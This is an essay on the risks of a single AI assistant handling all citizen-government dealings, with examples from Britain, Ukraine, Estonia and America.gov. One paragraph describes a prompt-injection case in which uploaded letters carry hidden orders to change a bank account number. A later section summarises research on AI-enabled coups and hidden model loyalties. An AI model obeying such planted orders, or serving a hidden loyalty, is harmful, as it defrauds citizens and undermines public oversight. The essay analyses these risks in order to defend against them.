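# Risks of one AI system handling all dealings between citizens and government

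## How a single government assistant works and where governments have got to

A state assistant is an AI system, run by or for a government, that answers people's questions about public services or carries out steps for them. Most are chatbots on a government website or in a government app. Someone types "how do I renew my passport?" and gets back a paragraph and a link. A modern state consists of hundreds of bodies with their own websites, forms, phone lines and vocabulary. A person who has just lost a job or had a parent die may have to deal with six of them, so a tool that can list the six in the right order is useful.

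Several governments want their assistant to be the first place people go, and some plans come close to making it the only place. It would then be a single channel, meaning one route through which people must, or in practice do, deal with every public body. Whether and how this would be dangerous depends a good deal on which part of the underlying system there would be only one of. Governments built most of that system long before anyone had a usable chatbot.

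### The layers under the chat box

The top layer is the website or app where people read information, ask questions and submit forms. The next is digital identity, a login strong enough that a public body will treat whoever holds it as a particular legal person. In Estonia that means a state ID card or a key on a phone, plus a PIN. In the United States it increasingly means an account with Login.gov, the federal sign-in service. The data exchange layer below that is the shared system public bodies use to request records from each other's registries. The registries hold records of population, land, vehicles and taxed income. The bottom layer is the deciding office, which has the legal power to grant, refuse or certify something and has to answer for the result in court.

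The best-known data exchange layer is Estonia's X-Road, in service since 2001. Each public body keeps its own records and runs its own gateway, although people often describe X-Road as a central database. When the social insurance office needs someone's address, its gateway signs and encrypts a request and sends it to the population registry's gateway. That gateway passes the request to the registry's system only if the registry has given the office access to that kind of data. Both sides keep a time-stamped log. The only central part is a list of members and their certificates. Ukraine's equivalent, Trembita, has much the same design.

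A request for an income certificate, which banks and housing offices ask for as proof of earnings, shows how such an assistant works. It was the first service that Ukraine's state assistant, Diia.AI, could deliver. A woman in Lviv opens the chat and writes that she needs proof of her income for last year. The assistant has to work out which document she means and for which months, and may ask her. She has already signed in, so the system can identify her by her verified taxpayer number instead of a typed name. The portal then builds a message with fixed fields (who is asking, about whom, for which document, for which period) and sends it through the exchange layer to the tax service. Software there looks up her number, finds what her employers reported paying her, and returns a signed document to her account.

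The certificate is issued if the rows exist in the register, so nobody had to decide anything. For a housing subsidy, an office would have to apply the law to her case and could refuse, and she could appeal.

In this example, the language model only turned one loosely worded sentence into a well-formed request, and everything after that could have started from a button on a web page. This matters to the argument about single assistants because a country can have one or several of each layer, independently of the others. It could license ten competing assistants and still have one identity service, a single point of failure whose breakdown would stop all ten. Estonia has the opposite arrangement, with a common entrance to separate registries.

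### From a question to an answer

If someone asks whether she can keep a carer's benefit while working part-time, a language model relying only on its training data might use last year's earnings limit, another country's rules or an unreliable forum post. State assistants therefore use retrieval, in which the system looks up passages in a chosen set of official pages and gives them to the model before it answers.

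The preparation happens in advance. The operator cuts the official pages into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system scores every passage *d* against the question *q*, typically by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

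sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The system keeps the handful of passages with the highest scores. Many operators also run a keyword search, because vector search handles form numbers and exact names badly.

Next the software assembles one long text from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see), the passages, the conversation so far and the new question. The model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. Filters usually run before and after the model. The first can reject questions on topics the operator has excluded, such as party politics. The second can check the draft for personal data or for claims that none of the passages support. For common or delicate questions, the operator can also skip the model and return a cached answer, a stored text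 that everyone receives word for word.

Retrieval reduces some errors but not others. If the search misses the right page, the model may fill the gap from its training data. If two departments' pages contradict each other, as sometimes happens, the model may pick one or blend both. After its first public trial of GOV.UK Chat, the UK's Government Digital Service judged the answers not yet accurate enough for a site as trusted as GOV.UK.

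The operator can change what the assistant tells people by editing the set of pages it draws on, the system prompt, the filters or the stored answers. Each edit takes minutes, doesn't require a new model and is invisible to users. Some of the answers to political questions from America.gov, the new US federal assistant, changed within days of its launch.

### What changes when the assistant can act

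An acting assistant files forms, orders documents or makes payments as well as giving information. Adding this ability takes only a small technical change. Developers give the model a list of functions it may request, each with named fields, such as *order certificate* with a person, a type and a period. To use a function, the model writes a request with the fields filled in, instead of prose. Ordinary software checks and runs the request, then returns the result so that the model can go on to the next step.

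Moving from answering questions to acting for people is a large practical step. An assistant that only answers questions can serve anonymous visitors, but one that acts for them has to know who they are, so it must connect to an identity system. Its mistakes can also do harm more directly. A wrong answer about a deadline harms the user only if she relies on it, and she may still check. But if the assistant submits a form with the wrong income figure, it has made an incorrect statement to the state in her name, which someone will have to undo.

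Errors also add up across steps. If a task takes six steps and the assistant gets each right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right in 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89 of cases, so about one task in nine goes wrong. This is a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent and good software catches some errors. This risk is why designers put a confirmation screen in front of anything hard to reverse.

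People upload letters and PDFs, which may contain hostile instructions aimed at the model, such as an order to change a bank account number. These can at worst spoil an answer if the assistant only answers questions, but an assistant that can act and has broad permissions could carry them out. A cautious operator therefore gives an acting assistant narrow permissions and has ordinary software refuse anything outside them.

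### What people mean by "one" assistant

Much of the disagreement about single assistants comes from people using "one" for different things.

*One entrance* means that people can reach every service from the same place, even if other routes still exist. This doesn't require AI; Shanghai, for example, offers its public services through a single app. The risk is mostly that people will default to the single entrance out of habit and because it is prominent.

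*One underlying model* means that the same language model produces the answers, even if citizens reach it through many services. Twenty agencies could each buy a chatbot from a different supplier, and all twenty suppliers could be reselling the same model. The chatbots would seem different but would tend to make mistakes on the same questions or with the same people. These are called correlated errors.

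*No other way in* means that the alternatives have closed, whether by law or by circumstance. This is a single channel in the strict sense, and it can happen without anyone choosing it. For example, an office sees that most people use the app, so it shortens counter hours. The phone queue grows, more people give up on calling, and the drop in phone use then seems to justify closing the line.

These do not always occur together. A government can have one entrance and several models behind it, or one model behind many entrances, and either can coexist with a staffed counter in every town. I suspect most participants would admit that confusing these meanings is the easiest mistake to make in this debate. A minister defends having one entrance while a critic attacks the closing of counters, and neither addresses the other's argument.

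### Britain, Ukraine, Estonia and Singapore

From 2012 onwards, GOV.UK replaced the separate websites of UK government departments, which gave the Government Digital Service an unusually tidy body of text for an assistant to search. GOV.UK Chat, which only answers questions, began as an experiment in 2023 with about a thousand invited users. A second trial opened in November 2024 to as many as 15,000 business users, through links on a limited number of business pages. When the government released its GOV.UK app in July 2025, it said the chatbot would be added later.

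The assistant that can act for users is a separate project. In January 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had chosen it to help build and pilot this assistant for GOV.UK. The pilot starts by helping people look for work, find training and understand what support they can get. Anthropic's engineers work alongside the Government Digital Service's, and the company promised users control over what the assistant remembers about them. The 2024 trial of Chat ran on an OpenAI model, so Britain is moving towards a single point of access but has not committed to a single model. Phone lines and jobcentres remain, so Britain doesn't have "one" system in the strictest sense.

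Ukraine has gone further in letting an assistant carry out tasks. Its app Diia, which dates from 2020, holds digital passports and driving licences with the same legal force as the physical ones, and more than 20 million people use it. The Ministry of Digital Transformation opened Diia.AI as a test version on the Diia web portal in September 2025, and presented it as the first national assistant to deliver a public service within the chat. It answered questions about services and could issue the income certificate described above. Its move to phones in May 2026 matters because the phone app is where Ukrainians already keep their documents and prove who they are. Diia.AI has one entrance and one operator, but people can still get services through the portal's ordinary forms and at local service centres that handle paperwork in person.

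Estonia, whose digital infrastructure is widely admired, designed its assistant differently. The name Bürokratt combines "bureaucrat" with *kratt*, a creature of Estonian folklore that works for its master. The concept dates from 2020, and the Information System Authority, which also runs X-Road, develops the software. The plan describes a network of chatbots, one on each participating body's website, with no single model that everything depends on. A person can ask any of them a question. If the question belongs to another body, the chatbot passes it on, and a human official can take over when the software gets stuck. Early versions of the plan also had people reaching the state by voice through commercial assistants they already owned. The chatbots that agencies have put on their sites do less, mainly answering questions and handing conversations to staff.

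Singapore offers the clearest older example of one system serving many agencies. Its Ask Jamie assistant, which dates from 2014, appeared on the websites of some 70 agencies with the same name and cartoon face, while each agency supplied its own answers. Jamie matched questions to prepared replies, so its record is of limited use in judging systems that write their own. The government's newer chatbot is still a test, so it provides little evidence of what happens when a whole population relies on such a system.

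### America.gov

The United States started late but then moved very quickly. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a National Design Studio and the post of Chief Design Officer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Improves our Nation Through Better Design* (2025) described the job as improving the usability and look of digital and physical federal services. The post went to Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb. On 29 September 2026 Trump unveiled America.gov, which Gebbia's team had developed. According to New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026), it is intended to become "the first stop" for people seeking federal services.

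At launch, America.gov is an assistant that answers questions. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that it covers benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and draws its answers from more than 29,000 official sources. People can speak to it or upload a PDF. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, notes that the site advertises turning "29,000 websites into one", but a source need not be a website. The number measures how much text the retrieval step can search, not how current or consistent that text is.

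Kelly (2026) confirms in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* that the service uses Google's Gemini models. Kelly also writes of helping 100 million people reach federal services faster, but the post went up on launch day, so that figure must be a goal rather than a count.

The website would be just a better search page without the executive order that Trump signed the same day, number 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov". The order calls the site "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government". The fullest account of its sections is *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a commentary blog on the Federal Register. According to that account, agencies must connect their covered services, meaning those with more than 100,000 users a year. This threshold takes in nearly everything that an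 ordinary household deals with but leaves out small programmes, where people may need the most help.

Tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's running summary of presidential orders, *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, lists the same exemptions and adds that the General Services Administration (GSA), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Design Studio must set up the portal together. It is striking that tax filing is exempt, since it's the one dealing with the federal government that most adults have every year.

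The order also makes Login.gov the authentication service for America.gov and requires every agency to finish connecting to it. This builds on an OMB memo from August, the White House's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), which makes Login.gov the universal sign-on for online public services at all agencies, with some stated exceptions. According to Login.gov's *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026), people could use an account at only just over 50 federal and state agencies that month. GSA, which runs Login.gov and leads the work, argues that a single account means fewer passwords for the public, less duplicate spending for agencies and stronger defences against fraud.

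Robles (2026) reported in *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* that the memo still lets agencies offer commercial sign-in services such as ID.me alongside Login.gov, though the administration strongly encourages them to promote the government's service.

The American design therefore relies mainly on the identity layer. There's no federal X-Road, and the order expressly disclaims any central system of records about the American people, so agencies keep their own. Bureaucracy Times sensibly points out that this promise and the Login.gov mandate concern different things, since records can stay where they are while a single credential opens all of them. The blog rightly labels this an inference from the text, but I can't see how it could be wrong given the layers described above. It also explains an apparent contradiction at the launch, where Gebbia said that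 nobody has to log in. That is true of the question box, but it can't be true once the site starts handling someone's Medicare enrolment.

Oberoi says support for forms, applications and renewals will start in 2027, which would turn America.gov into an acting assistant, or at least the front end of one. At the launch Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, presented a plan under which people would verify their identity once through Login.gov and pass the result to his agency, the Social Security Administration and Veterans Affairs. Much of the detail will depend on an implementation memo that OMB has 90 days to produce, which makes it due on 28 December 2026, counting from the signing.

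America.gov clearly has one entrance and uses a single company's models. It is less clear whether people will have another way to reach government services. WBAP's *Trump Signs Order To Make America.gov A One-Stop Federal Services Site* (2026) describes a single *online* entry point, and neither Bureaucracy Times nor Greenberg Traurig mentions a clause closing offices, phone lines or the agencies' own sites. The older federal portal, USAGov's *Making government services easier to find*, has a phone number at the top of its page. But Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*, stresses how many services agencies must now integrate, and each integration gives an agency with a tight budget another reason to question whether it needs its own call centre.

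## The case for one state assistant

People who want one state assistant usually start with the example of someone who needs several services at once. A poor American woman who has just had a baby may qualify for health cover through Medicaid, cash through Temporary Assistance for Needy Families and food money through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. Three federal agencies oversee these programmes, and a different state or local office delivers each. Reformers use her as an example in a plan on the law and policy site Just Security, and complain that she has to piece the three together herself.

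A blog post by Britain's Government Digital Service makes the case for GOV.UK Chat with the example of a new parent who asks what help is available. One reply combines the support from the tax authority, the benefits department and the Department for Education, so the parent doesn't need to know that three departments are involved. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran Ukraine's digital ministry when Diia.AI opened, wants the same thing on a larger scale. In *Diia.AI*, he says the app originally aimed to make government as easy as ordering a taxi, and he expects the assistant to become "the single access point for all public services on the portal". The makers of America.gov promise much the same. Ough (2026) defends them in *America.gov is taking on dysfunctional bureaucracy*, arguing that Americans face a bewildering array of forms while other Western countries have modernised.

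The comments under the British post are better evidence than the example in it. The post was about a chatbot, but people used the comments to ask for a refund of a visa charge, a provisional driving licence, a tax adviser and a new phone number on their account. Staff answered most of them with a link to the right contact page. This supports the advocates, since people evidently will type their problems into any box that appears to belong to the government. But many of these commenters needed help logging in or passing an identity check rather than information, and an assistant that only answers questions would have sent them the same link.

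### What it costs to claim

The academic support for a single entrance comes mostly from the theory of administrative burden, which the American policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan set out in their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*. The theory describes the burdens, apart from money, that people face in getting something the law already entitles them to. Learning costs are the effort of finding out which programmes exist, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the work of dealing with forms, documents, interviews and renewals. Psychological costs are the stigma of asking and the stress of depending on an office's decision.

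Economists who study benefits use a similar idea, which fits in one line. A person claims if

p · B > L + C + S

where *B* is what the benefit is worth to her, *p* is the chance she thinks she has of getting it, and *L*, *C* and *S* are the learning, compliance and psychological costs. Since the costs hardly depend on the size of the benefit, small benefits are the first that people leave alone. The costs also weigh most on people who are ill, exhausted or poor readers, who may need the money more than anyone.

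An assistant that knows every service should help most with *L*. In Ukraine, someone whose home has been damaged by a strike can describe what happened, and Diia.AI will point her to the eRestoration compensation scheme, even if she has never heard of it, and explain how to submit photographs. According to a case study from Apolitical, a learning platform for civil servants, the old system rewarded people who already knew which portal to use and what officials call things. The assistant also raises *p*, because a person who hears that she probably qualifies has more reason to try.

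The effect on *C* depends on what the assistant can do. In the United States, separate benefit applications make people answer the same questions, attend interviews and prove the same facts several times, and Digital Government Hub (2025) links this to lower enrolment among those who qualify. In recommendations reported by Boston University, researchers on administrative burden want applications for several benefits to offer "one entrance and no wrong door", with answers carried over from earlier forms. An assistant that can act on a person's behalf could do this. America.gov at launch can tell people which form they need, but they still have to fill it in themselves.

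The effect on psychological costs is harder to predict. In *Paperwork, lines, hours on hold* (Mosley, 2026), the journalist Annie Lowrey, who calls all this the "time tax", says of bad treatment by officials that "we don't trust" the government. A machine that responds patiently and without judgement might spare people some of the shame, but it might equally add to the feeling that nobody is listening. None of the published results for these assistants shows which effect is larger. Apolitical reports satisfaction scores above 80 per cent for Diia.AI, but those come from people who chose to try it.

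The Ukrainian ministry's time savings are also projections, of more than a million citizen-hours a year and 30 per cent fewer enquiries for staff to handle. Spread over Diia's nearly 23 million users, a million hours is under three minutes each a year. That is a fair return on cheap software but a small gain for most people. Any large gain would have to come from the minority who otherwise wouldn't have claimed at all.

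### Money that nobody collects

According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers* (November 2026), more than $227 billion in benefits that Congress has authorised goes undelivered each year.

Nobody records the claims that people don't make, so estimates of unclaimed benefits rest on modelling. Britain's official figures for Pension Credit, a top-up for poor pensioners, show how this works. The Department for Work and Pensions counts the families who receive it, *R*, from its own records. For those who don't, it uses the Family Resources Survey, whose interviewers ask households about their income and savings. A model applies the benefit rules to the answers and estimates *E*, the number of families who qualify but get nothing. Then

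take-up = R / (R + E)

and the unclaimed money is roughly *E* times the average award those families would have had. In recent years take-up has come out at around 65 per cent, so about one entitled family in three goes without.

*E* is the weak part. People forget a savings account or understate their income, and either mistake can make someone look entitled who isn't. A national total adds up these errors across many programmes, each with its own income rules. *E* also includes people who know about the benefit but don't think it's worth the bother, and people whose applications an office wrongly refused. So $227 billion is a rough estimate of the gap, and a much weaker guide to how far an assistant could close it.

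Shared application portals aren't new in the United States either. In 2007 only two states had an online portal for applying to several means-tested programmes, and by 2024, 45 did. The current gap exists even with those portals in place.

### One source to test and correct

Another argument for an official assistant is that people already ask commercial chatbots about benefits, visas and tax. If one of those chatbots gets a rule wrong, nobody in government can correct it, and no minister has to explain the error to parliament. On this view, a state assistant should be compared with those chatbots rather than with official web pages, which most people would not read carefully anyway.

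One assistant is also cheaper to test than many. Suppose an operator draws *n* questions at random from those people really ask, has experts mark the answers, and finds a share *p* wrong. The margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a single operator tests its assistant on 2,000 questions and finds 5 per cent of the answers wrong, it knows the error rate to within about one percentage point. If twenty departments ran their own chatbots on the same total budget, each could ask 100 questions and would know its error rate only to within about four points. That is too imprecise to tell a good chatbot from a rather bad one. When a single operator finds a mistake, it can also trace it to the page that caused it and correct it once for everybody. The Government Digital Service asks departments building their own public chatbots to get in touch early, partly to avoid paying for the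 same thing twice.

Thousands of web pages do have one advantage here. A page reads the same for everybody, and a journalist or a welfare adviser can save a copy and compare it with next month's. A conversation exists only for the person who had it. Fedorov grants that Diia.AI may give different answers to identical questions, and presents this as flexibility. For someone checking the system it means that a right answer today doesn't guarantee a right one tomorrow. The operator can see all the conversations and run all the tests, while everyone else sees fragments. So a single source is easier to hold to account only if its operator publishes the test questions, the results and a record of changes. If it doesn't, the government has gained a convenient tool for correcting itself and the public has lost a way of checking whether it did. (How often such assistants get things wrong, and who bears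 the cost, comes later.)

### Help before anyone asks

The most ambitious supporters want the assistant to contact citizens before they ask for help. *Have you met CHARLIE?*, a 2024 essay from Cambridge, opens with an imagined phone alert in which an AI likeness of King Charles tells the owner that their passport is about to expire and offers to help fill in the renewal form. Later, a user says she is expecting a child, and the assistant bundles the antenatal classes, tax exemptions and childcare support. The hope is that citizens would come to see government as an advocate looking out for them. In the inequality above, *L* falls to nearly nothing, since the citizen doesn't even have to know that she has a problem.

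Writers on the "agentic state" extend this to the whole administration. In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) examined how AI agents would change each of ten functional layers of government. The Living Library's short notice of the paper describes these agents as systems that "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human intervention". Luukas Ilves was Estonia's chief information officer and then advised Fedorov's office, which helps explain why Fedorov's op-ed uses the same vocabulary and looks forward to a state where "a single user request leads directly to results". ComplexDiscovery describes an October 2025 edition with twelve layers and more than 20 further contributors.

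If the state knows enough to offer a benefit unasked, though, it often knows enough to pay it automatically. Moynihan and Herd (2026), in *Automating the Bribe State*, define automation as using administrative data to verify that someone qualifies and then giving them the benefit, which moves all the burdens onto the state. Some Medicaid renewals already work this way, as did the expanded Child Tax Credit during the pandemic. Moynihan and Herd see a strong case for doing more of it, but warn that the Trump administration has used automatic payments for political ends, with letters in which the president takes the credit. Such payments need an accurate register and a bank account number but no conversation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that advocates promise would come from the assistant.

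### The systems behind the door

On 30 October 2026, a month after America.gov launched, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) reported a proposal from a group of former government technologists. They want to go beyond a single online portal and change the underlying systems that decide eligibility and enrol people in federal and state programmes. The complaint that a portal is not enough extends beyond people who served earlier administrations. *America.gov Built a Front Door. Show Us the House* (Rogers, 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, makes it too.

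Evidence from benefit screening tools mostly supports advocates of a single state assistant. MyFriendBen, a free American website, asks a few questions and lists the benefits a household may qualify for, so it is a fairly direct test of whether making benefits easier to find helps people. The Urban Institute's evaluation, summarised in PeerTA's *How Digital Eligibility Screening Tools Can Improve Access to Public Benefits*, found that many users discovered programmes they hadn't known about. Most of those who then applied for something new got at least one approval, but many people still needed help after screening. Maryland has had a state-run screener since December 2024. According to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Modernizing Benefit Access*, one short form there replaces visits to three websites. The form makes it easier to learn about benefits, but it doesn't decide claims.

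In some states, Digital Government Hub explains, a single application feeds several separate programme systems. The programmes may also define the same word differently. Tech Viaduct, a group of former federal technologists attached to a Democratic think tank, gives the example of a veteran who is sleeping at a friend's house with his children. Under the housing department's definition he isn't homeless, but under the education department's definition his children are. According to Government Executive's *Government service delivery needs standard definitions, former government tech leaders say* (2026), the group wants Congress to align such terms, and a co-author of its paper said this would make it possible for software to serve as a single front door. On that view, the law has to change before the assistant can work properly. A language model can explain to the veteran why the two departments'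 answers differ, but it can't change the definitions that produce them.

Ough's own example supports this. He mentions that a federal worker's retirement claim can take months, and no chat window will shorten that unless somebody changes how the office processes the claim. Even Diia.AI's first service, the income certificate, has this problem. When a public housing office asks for one, the citizen has to get a document from one part of the state to show to another. The assistant makes this quick, but a direct request between the two offices would make it unnecessary.

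Lawmakers write other burdens into the rules on purpose. From January 2027, all American states must check many Medicaid recipients' eligibility twice a year and verify more people's work. Wolf (2026), in *Code for America and State of Maryland Partner to Streamline Medicaid Eligibility*, expects this to add considerably to the paperwork. Herd and Moynihan have long argued that lawmakers use burdens to make policy without saying so. An assistant can help someone report her working hours correctly, but she still has to report them.

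Reformers who accept this disagree about what to build instead. Public Benefits Studio (2026), a federal team, found that most large programmes already have integrated eligibility and enrolment systems. It suggested building on the National Verifier, which automates checks for Lifeline, a phone and internet discount. Participants in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Digital State Capacity After the Age of DOGE* want to abolish applications, but with eligibility checked locally and without leaving data trails that someone could exploit. Both approaches would reduce the compliance burden far more than a better entry point could, and neither requires a single one.

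### What the advocates concede

Advocates of a single assistant claim less than their slogans suggest. The Government Digital Service calls GOV.UK Chat "an additional choice" and says it can only be as good as the pages that departments write. It is also working on ways to pass people to a department's own staff or software when the assistant can't help. Fedorov's "single access point" covers only the services on the portal, not the whole state. The Ukrainian team worries about reliability as use grows, and about the cost and loss of sovereignty that come with using a model run outside government. Ilves and colleagues call their first version "a starting point, not a finished product".

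Even the Cambridge essay with the talking king accepts that an assistant which anticipates needs could invade people's privacy and steer vulnerable users the wrong way. It proposes encrypting the data on the user's phone and letting her decide which events in her life to mention. That would protect her, but she would lose some of the help the assistant could offer before she asked, since it could no longer act on what she hadn't told it.

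## The case for keeping separate and human channels

In September 2024 New Zealand's digital minister, Judith Collins, announced a chatbot called GovGPT as a first step towards a digital "front door". The government's chief digital officer, Paul James, also wanted government to feel like one organisation to the people using it, but he advised against copying Shanghai. According to RNZ's *Adopting a single AI app for govt poses hacking threat* (2024), he told a committee of MPs that December that Shanghai had put 1,200 services on one app and told its agencies to turn off their own channels, which he said created "a single point of risk and failure".

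Shanghai's app, Suishenban, absorbed more than 50 mobile services that city departments had run separately, according to U4SSC's *Compendium of survey results on integrated digital solutions for city platforms*. People use it for health care, schooling, marriage, pensions, traffic and insurance. City News Service reports that a linked QR code has 88 million users and has worked as a Metro pass. By May 2026 the platform offered 3,156 service items and had 89.27 million registered individual users, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2026). The city has about 25 million residents, so many of those accounts must belong to people who live elsewhere.

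James's description fits Shanghai's phone services, which have a single entrance, better than its counters. The city still runs staffed service centres and a citizens' hotline. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality on Accelerating the 'AI + Government Services' Reform* (2025) sets targets of a "15-minute" circle of service centres and a first reply from a human within one minute. It also expects the city's AI assistant, Xiao Shen, to resolve 80 per cent of enquiries, which would leave one in five for somebody else to handle.

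New Zealand has since launched its own app. On its website, Govt.nz, the government calls the app "completely optional" and promises that other routes will remain. James told The Listener that it would suit simpler, more transactional services. Opponents of a single channel want other routes to be kept permanently, preferably as a legal right. They worry that nobody will catch errors or refuse orders, and that some people won't be able to use the system. Each of these problems calls for a different kind of second channel.

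### When the adviser and the clerk are the same system

Someone applying for a carer's benefit has traditionally dealt with several people. An adviser, perhaps at a charity, tells her whether she qualifies. A clerk applies the rules, she gets a letter with the result and the reasons, and someone files a record of what she declared and when. If the adviser misreads the earnings limit, the clerk's decision exposes the mistake. If the clerk misreads it, the adviser can tell her to appeal, and the record will show what she declared.

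The value of this depends on the two readings being independent:

P(wrong result) = P(first reader wrong) × P(second reader misses it, given that the first was wrong)

If a first reader gets 5 per cent of cases wrong and a second reader misses a fifth of those mistakes, 1 per cent of cases end with the wrong decision. If one model does both readings from the same retrieved pages, the second reading catches fewer of the mistakes and the error rate rises back towards 5 per cent. The same problem arises when a citizen asks the assistant whether its refusal was correct, because the system that made the decision is also checking it.

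How far the roles merge depends on the design. GOV.UK Chat takes over only the adviser's job. Diia.AI also submits the request and returns the document, but the tax service keeps the record. Austria has considered automating the decision as well. In September 2026 its MPs were about to debate a bill that would let authorities issue fully automated decisions without prior human approval. The digital rights group epicenter.works objected in an open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026). The group accepts full automation for low-risk mass procedures with clear rules, but criticizes the bill for hardly distinguishing language models from older rule-based software and for leaving later regulations to settle which matters authorities may automate.

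Separate offices check each other only if somebody compares their answers. The American housing and education departments, for example, can disagree about whether a family is homeless without either noticing a problem. A single system that reads everything may be better at spotting such disagreements. In a New Zealand pilot described in Govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked*, an assistant searching many agencies' pages turned up duplicate, outdated and contradictory information. But it also sometimes tried to fill in forms or judge eligibility itself, which confused people and duplicated the agencies' own tools. The team concluded that an assistant should guide people to those tools and leave the transactions to them. This keeps advice separate from transactions with few drawbacks.

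### Officials who can refuse

In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese consul in Lithuania, issued more than two thousand transit visas to refugees, most of them Jewish, against his ministry's instructions. His job was stamping documents, which governments now want to automate. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that front-line staff like him effectively make policy, because rules never cover every case and someone has to decide what to do with the person at the desk.

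*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the point. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Once AI systems can do their work, the plotter needs far fewer of them. The paper's main concerns are systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in systems that everyone else trusts, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable models.

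*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and staff. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens and citizens lose influence, even if nobody plans it and each step looks like an improvement in service.

Neither paper is mainly about enquiry desks, and a passport chatbot is not an army. What connects them to state assistants is the number of people who have to cooperate. Suppose a ministry wants to tell one group of applicants, falsely, that they don't qualify. If *N* people must carry out the order, and each independently refuses or leaks it with probability *r*, the chance that at least one does so is

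1 − (1 − r)^N

If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99 per cent among 500 clerks and about 5 per cent among five engineers who can edit a system prompt. Real clerks take their lead from their colleagues, so the first figure is too high, but only a very large error would close the gap. A model can refuse as well, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models not to help with illegal seizures of power. But the operator chooses the model, and replacing one that refuses would attract less attention than replacing 500 clerks.

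One objection to relying on human officials is that most of them obey. The letter from epicenter.works cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which discriminatory risk profiling led to false fraud accusations against some 26,000 families and the government eventually resigned. Human officials, though, had pursued those families for years. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority was acting wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it came to light only in 2020. It then helped establish who had known what, but it hadn't stopped the authority's wrongdoing.

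Officials' discretion can also work against citizens. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused marriage licences to same-sex couples who were legally entitled to them. Discrimination is usually less visible. The economists Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos emailed simple enquiries to some 19,000 local public offices across the United States, varying only the sender's name. About 72 per cent replied when the name sounded white and 68 per cent when it sounded black. An operator could run the same test on an AI assistant overnight and correct any bias it found, which is much harder to do with thousands of offices.

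The argument for keeping human channels needs only the claim that officials and software fail in different ways. It can't rest on officials being wiser or kinder. When both are available, a person ignored by a prejudiced clerk or misled by the assistant can try the other.

### People who cannot or will not go online

*The EU is digital by default, but human by right* (Prajapati, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of Europeans used the internet every week in 2025, but 40 per cent lacked basic digital skills. The EU's statistical office defines having these skills as being able to do at least one simple task in each of five areas. The share of people with these skills ranges from 84 per cent in the Netherlands to 32 per cent in Romania. About 4 per cent of Europeans have never been online, compared with about a tenth of Germans in their late sixties and early seventies.

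The 40 per cent figure probably overstates how many people an assistant would shut out. Someone who fails Eurostat's test might still be able to ask a question aloud, and an assistant that answers in plain language could suit her better than a website. She would have more trouble with an assistant that acts on her behalf, which needs a secure login and usually a smartphone. The minimum share shut out is close to the 4 per cent who have never been online.

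Some groups face several barriers at once. In *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services*, Lynch discusses GovGPT and lists older people, people in rural areas without a connection, Māori and Pacific communities, and people whose disability or language makes communication difficult. She notes that the chatbot's poor pronunciation of te reo Māori had already held it back. She also quotes Hetan Shah of the British Academy as saying that digitisation can be "a code word for cost-cutting".

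Computer Weekly's *From Whitehall to WhatsApp* reports Amnesty International's warning that unchecked use of AI in British public services could exclude disabled people. Even a technology supplier quoted in the article wants digital, phone and in-person routes to run side by side. A single alternative to digital services isn't enough, because many deaf people can't use a phone line and some people can't leave the house to visit a counter.

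Digital rights groups also defend people who could use a digital channel but don't want to. Digitalcourage, a German association, is petitioning to add a ban on forced digital use to the constitution's equality article. *The Right to Stay Offline in the Age of Digital Transformation* (Dao, 2026) bases such a right on autonomy as well as on equality and non-discrimination. A right based on equality alone could cover only those who can't cope online, whereas one based on autonomy covers anyone who would rather talk to a person.

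### Laws that guarantee another way in

Denmark has made digital self-service mandatory in many areas, but people who can't manage it can get an exemption if they ask. Prajapati explains that since 2023, an exemption from the official digital mailbox has also covered many other online services. The constitution of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein goes further by requiring personal, written and electronic access to public offices and courts and forbidding disadvantages for anyone based on the route they choose. The Swiss canton of Geneva has had a constitutional right to an offline life since 2023, according to EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right*.

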